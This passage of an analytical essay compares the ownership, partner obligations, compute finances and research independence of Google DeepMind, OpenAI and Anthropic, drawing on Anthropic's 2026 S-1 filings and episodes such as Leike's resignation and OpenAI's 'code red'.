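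Amazon and Google have very little formal say in how Anthropic is run. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says its business partners mostly hold non-voting shares. A company belonging to the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake, elects most of the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Anthropic's agreements also limit Amazon to 12% of the company and Google to 14.99%, but each investor can waive its own limit, so the lack of votes probably protects Anthropic better.

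DeepMind's founders have had nothing comparable since Google replaced them on its legal board in 2014.

### Chip design and access to Claude

Anthropic's work on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip, comes closest to product work for a partner. In November 2024, when Amazon invested another $4 billion, Anthropic announced that its engineers were working with Amazon's chip designers on future versions of Trainium. They were also writing code that controls the chip directly and contributing to the software Amazon provides with it. This work should improve Trainium, which Amazon rents to other customers, much as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve helps improve TPUs.

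Anthropic had good reason to do this work without being asked, since better chips make its own models cheaper to train. It also has alternatives to Amazon's chips. It runs its models on Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's as well, and manages them all as "a single, fungible pool", according to the prospectus passage quoted in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026). The announcement does not reveal whether Amazon could insist on the engineers' help if Anthropic wanted them for something else.

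Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude, Anthropic's family of models, to their cloud customers, and Anthropic pays each of them a fee on these sales. The three companies also buy Claude for their own use or for their products. Amazon, for example, has used it in the Alexa voice assistant.

Cloud marketplaces accounted for 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). That is about $7.8 billion of the $16.3 billion total. This reliance gives the partners influence that would not appear in a clause about research, because all three also sell competing models. Google could promote Gemini more heavily to companies that now buy Claude from it, although it would lose some fees and reduce the value of its Anthropic shares.

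### How these duties differ from DeepMind's

If Google wants an assistant that can answer its customers' phone calls, it can tell Google DeepMind to build one. Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models, so its own engineers can use them to build such an assistant, but OpenAI may decline to help. Amazon can pay for access to Claude but would have to negotiate for anything more.

A lab that must license its technology to a partner, buy from it or share revenue with it can still let its staff decide what to work on next. These obligations can affect what the staff can afford, though, because OpenAI cannot use the 20% of revenue it gives up to fund research.

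| | Google DeepMind | OpenAI with Microsoft | Anthropic with Amazon and Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the lab owes | Whatever work Google assigns, including the models for its products | A licence, a share of revenue and cloud purchases | Minimum cloud spending and fees on sales |
| Who sets the research plan | Leaders whom Google appoints | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Who can refuse new work | Staff can object, but Google decides | OpenAI, outside its contracts | Anthropic, outside its contracts |
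| Who employs the staff | Alphabet companies | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| What a dissatisfied partner can do | Replace the leaders, move teams or reduce their chips | Sue over a broken contract or rely more on its own models | Enforce minimum payments, withhold conditional funding or favour its own models |

The entries for OpenAI and Anthropic rely on what the companies chose to publish or were required to. Microsoft and OpenAI have released summaries of their agreements. Anthropic published several financing contracts with Amazon and Google, but blacked out large parts of them, including the revenue targets. American rules allow a company to black out only confidential details that are not material to investors. A major duty to build products for Amazon would probably be material and so hard to hide, but a smaller promise of engineering help could easily go unnoticed.

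A partner can also have a great deal of power that no contract gives it. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, its chief executive, in November 2023. Microsoft had no seat on the board and learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to accept. Altman returned as chief executive within five days.

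Microsoft could make a credible offer because it already had the computers and a licence to OpenAI's technology. Still, it succeeded only because the staff wanted Altman back. Google didn't need staff support to change the leadership of Google DeepMind in August 2026.

### Paying for the chips

OpenAI and Anthropic may choose their own research, but they have to find the money for it. Nobody has promised to cover their losses as Alphabet covered DeepMind's.

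Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, about 58 cents for every dollar of revenue. It made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the previous one. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the change to computing power that Anthropic rented on short contracts. The company's commitments for computing and infrastructure total $895.4 billion, roughly thirteen times its annual revenue at the third quarter's rate.

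That total overstates what Anthropic must pay. It includes up to $120.5 billion for capacity from SpaceXAI, which either company can cancel on 90 days' notice after the first few months of 2027. Anthropic is also in no immediate danger, since it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. But Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that its customers can leave at any time. Mowshowitz thought revenue growth of about 45% in three months was poor for Anthropic, and blamed it partly on models that had fallen behind its competitors'. A company with fixed bills this large has to keep releasing models that people will pay for, whatever its partners want.

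Anthropic then had new shareholders to satisfy as well. It priced its shares at $83 on 18 November and sold about 956 million of them, which would raise about $79 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). The new shareholders cannot outvote the founders, but they can sell their shares, and a falling share price would make it harder for Anthropic to raise money and to attract staff with shares.

### Leike's resignation and the code red

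Jan Leike, who led an OpenAI team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also said his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. When OpenAI set up the team in 2023, it promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then.

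Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had "a lot more to do". In a longer statement, he and Brockman defended the company's record and promised more rigorous testing, while admitting that nobody had a proven plan for reaching AGI safely. OpenAI broke up Leike's team, and he joined Anthropic later that month.

Altman's reply makes Leike's account more credible, because a chief executive would normally dispute such a charge if he could. Leike blamed OpenAI's own leaders and did not mention any demand from Microsoft. He complained that products had displaced safety work but did not say they had slowed progress towards AGI, and OpenAI could have neglected his team and still reached AGI sooner.

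In December 2025, OpenAI declared a "code red" in response to Google's Gemini 3. In a memo to staff, Altman prioritized making ChatGPT faster, more reliable and better at adapting to each user. He encouraged employees to move temporarily onto this work, and postponed projects on advertising, shopping, health and a personal assistant called Pulse.

OpenAI's managers played down the alarm. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications, said the extra effort had helped with GPT-5.2 but was not why the model came out that week, about nine days after the memo. Altman said Gemini 3 had affected OpenAI's business less than he had feared. Both had reason to sound calm, but Simo's explanation is believable because a large model takes months to develop.

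The postponed projects were mostly products, including advertising, which could have brought in money quickly. So the episode is weak evidence that products displaced long-term research at OpenAI. It is much better evidence of how fast a lab will, on its own initiative, move staff to defend its main product, since Microsoft appears to have had no part in the decision.

### Anthropic and slowing down

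Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, concluded from Anthropic's prospectus that the company will not slow down on its own in developing its most advanced models. It will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it considers other measures to control the pace useless unless the whole industry adopts them. He also reports that Anthropic's central business plan is recursive self-improvement, and that the company expects to lose to its competitors if it fails to achieve this.

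Anthropic was founded on the idea that AI could be extremely dangerous, so this is a striking plan to pitch to investors. Mowshowitz thinks the company played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to sound like a normal business.

Anthropic's argument for continuing deserves some weight, because if it stopped and its competitors did not, equally dangerous models might come from developers who took fewer precautions. But every competing lab could make the same argument, and it would justify almost any pace. Anthropic also has a financial reason to accept the argument, since it has to keep going to pay its bills.

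Anthropic's legal duties give it some room to act differently. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people affected by its conduct and with its public purpose, the responsible development of AI. In 2026 it gave up the Pentagon's business rather than drop its limits on military use. Commercial pressure therefore doesn't decide everything at Anthropic, although giving up one customer hurts the company far less than falling behind on its next model would.

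### What three labs can show about ownership

A lab can turn to products without an owner demanding it, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. OpenAI is a clear case, since in 2019 it gave its wish to avoid products as one reason for its deal with Microsoft.

The timing also suggests that all three labs were responding to the same change. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and, by its own account, decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. DeepMind did not release its chatbot Sparrow to the public that autumn. After ChatGPT came out in November, Anthropic released Claude in March 2023 and Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain in April. Google's ownership of DeepMind cannot explain why Anthropic acted at almost the same time.

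It is much harder to say how far DeepMind would have gone towards products without Google, because the labs differ in so many ways. DeepMind had spent more than a decade on games, neuroscience and biology by the time of the merger, while Anthropic's founders already knew when they started the company that larger language models worked better. OpenAI had promised to share the benefits of AGI broadly, and Anthropic wanted to influence how the industry handled safety, which gave it a reason to keep its models among the most capable. Any of these differences could affect a lab's choice of research as much as ownership does.

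The three are also survivors. Suleyman's own start-up, Inflection, built a chatbot that won too few paying customers, and in 2024 Microsoft hired him and most of his staff. But Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, raised billions of dollars for a new lab, Safe Superintelligence, before it had any product. Investors will evidently pay for pure research by a famous scientist, at least for a while. An independent DeepMind under Hassabis might have found similar funding, though probably not enough for work on the scale of Gemini.

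The cases are also connected. Google owns Google DeepMind, but it also invests in Anthropic, supplies it and competes with it. Microsoft has stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic. When Google rents TPUs to Anthropic, it helps Anthropic improve the models that Google DeepMind then has to match.

The comparison is more useful for disputes over a particular decision. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because it controlled its own contracts, and OpenAI could bring in Amazon by renegotiating with Microsoft. Google DeepMind would have needed Google's consent to do either.
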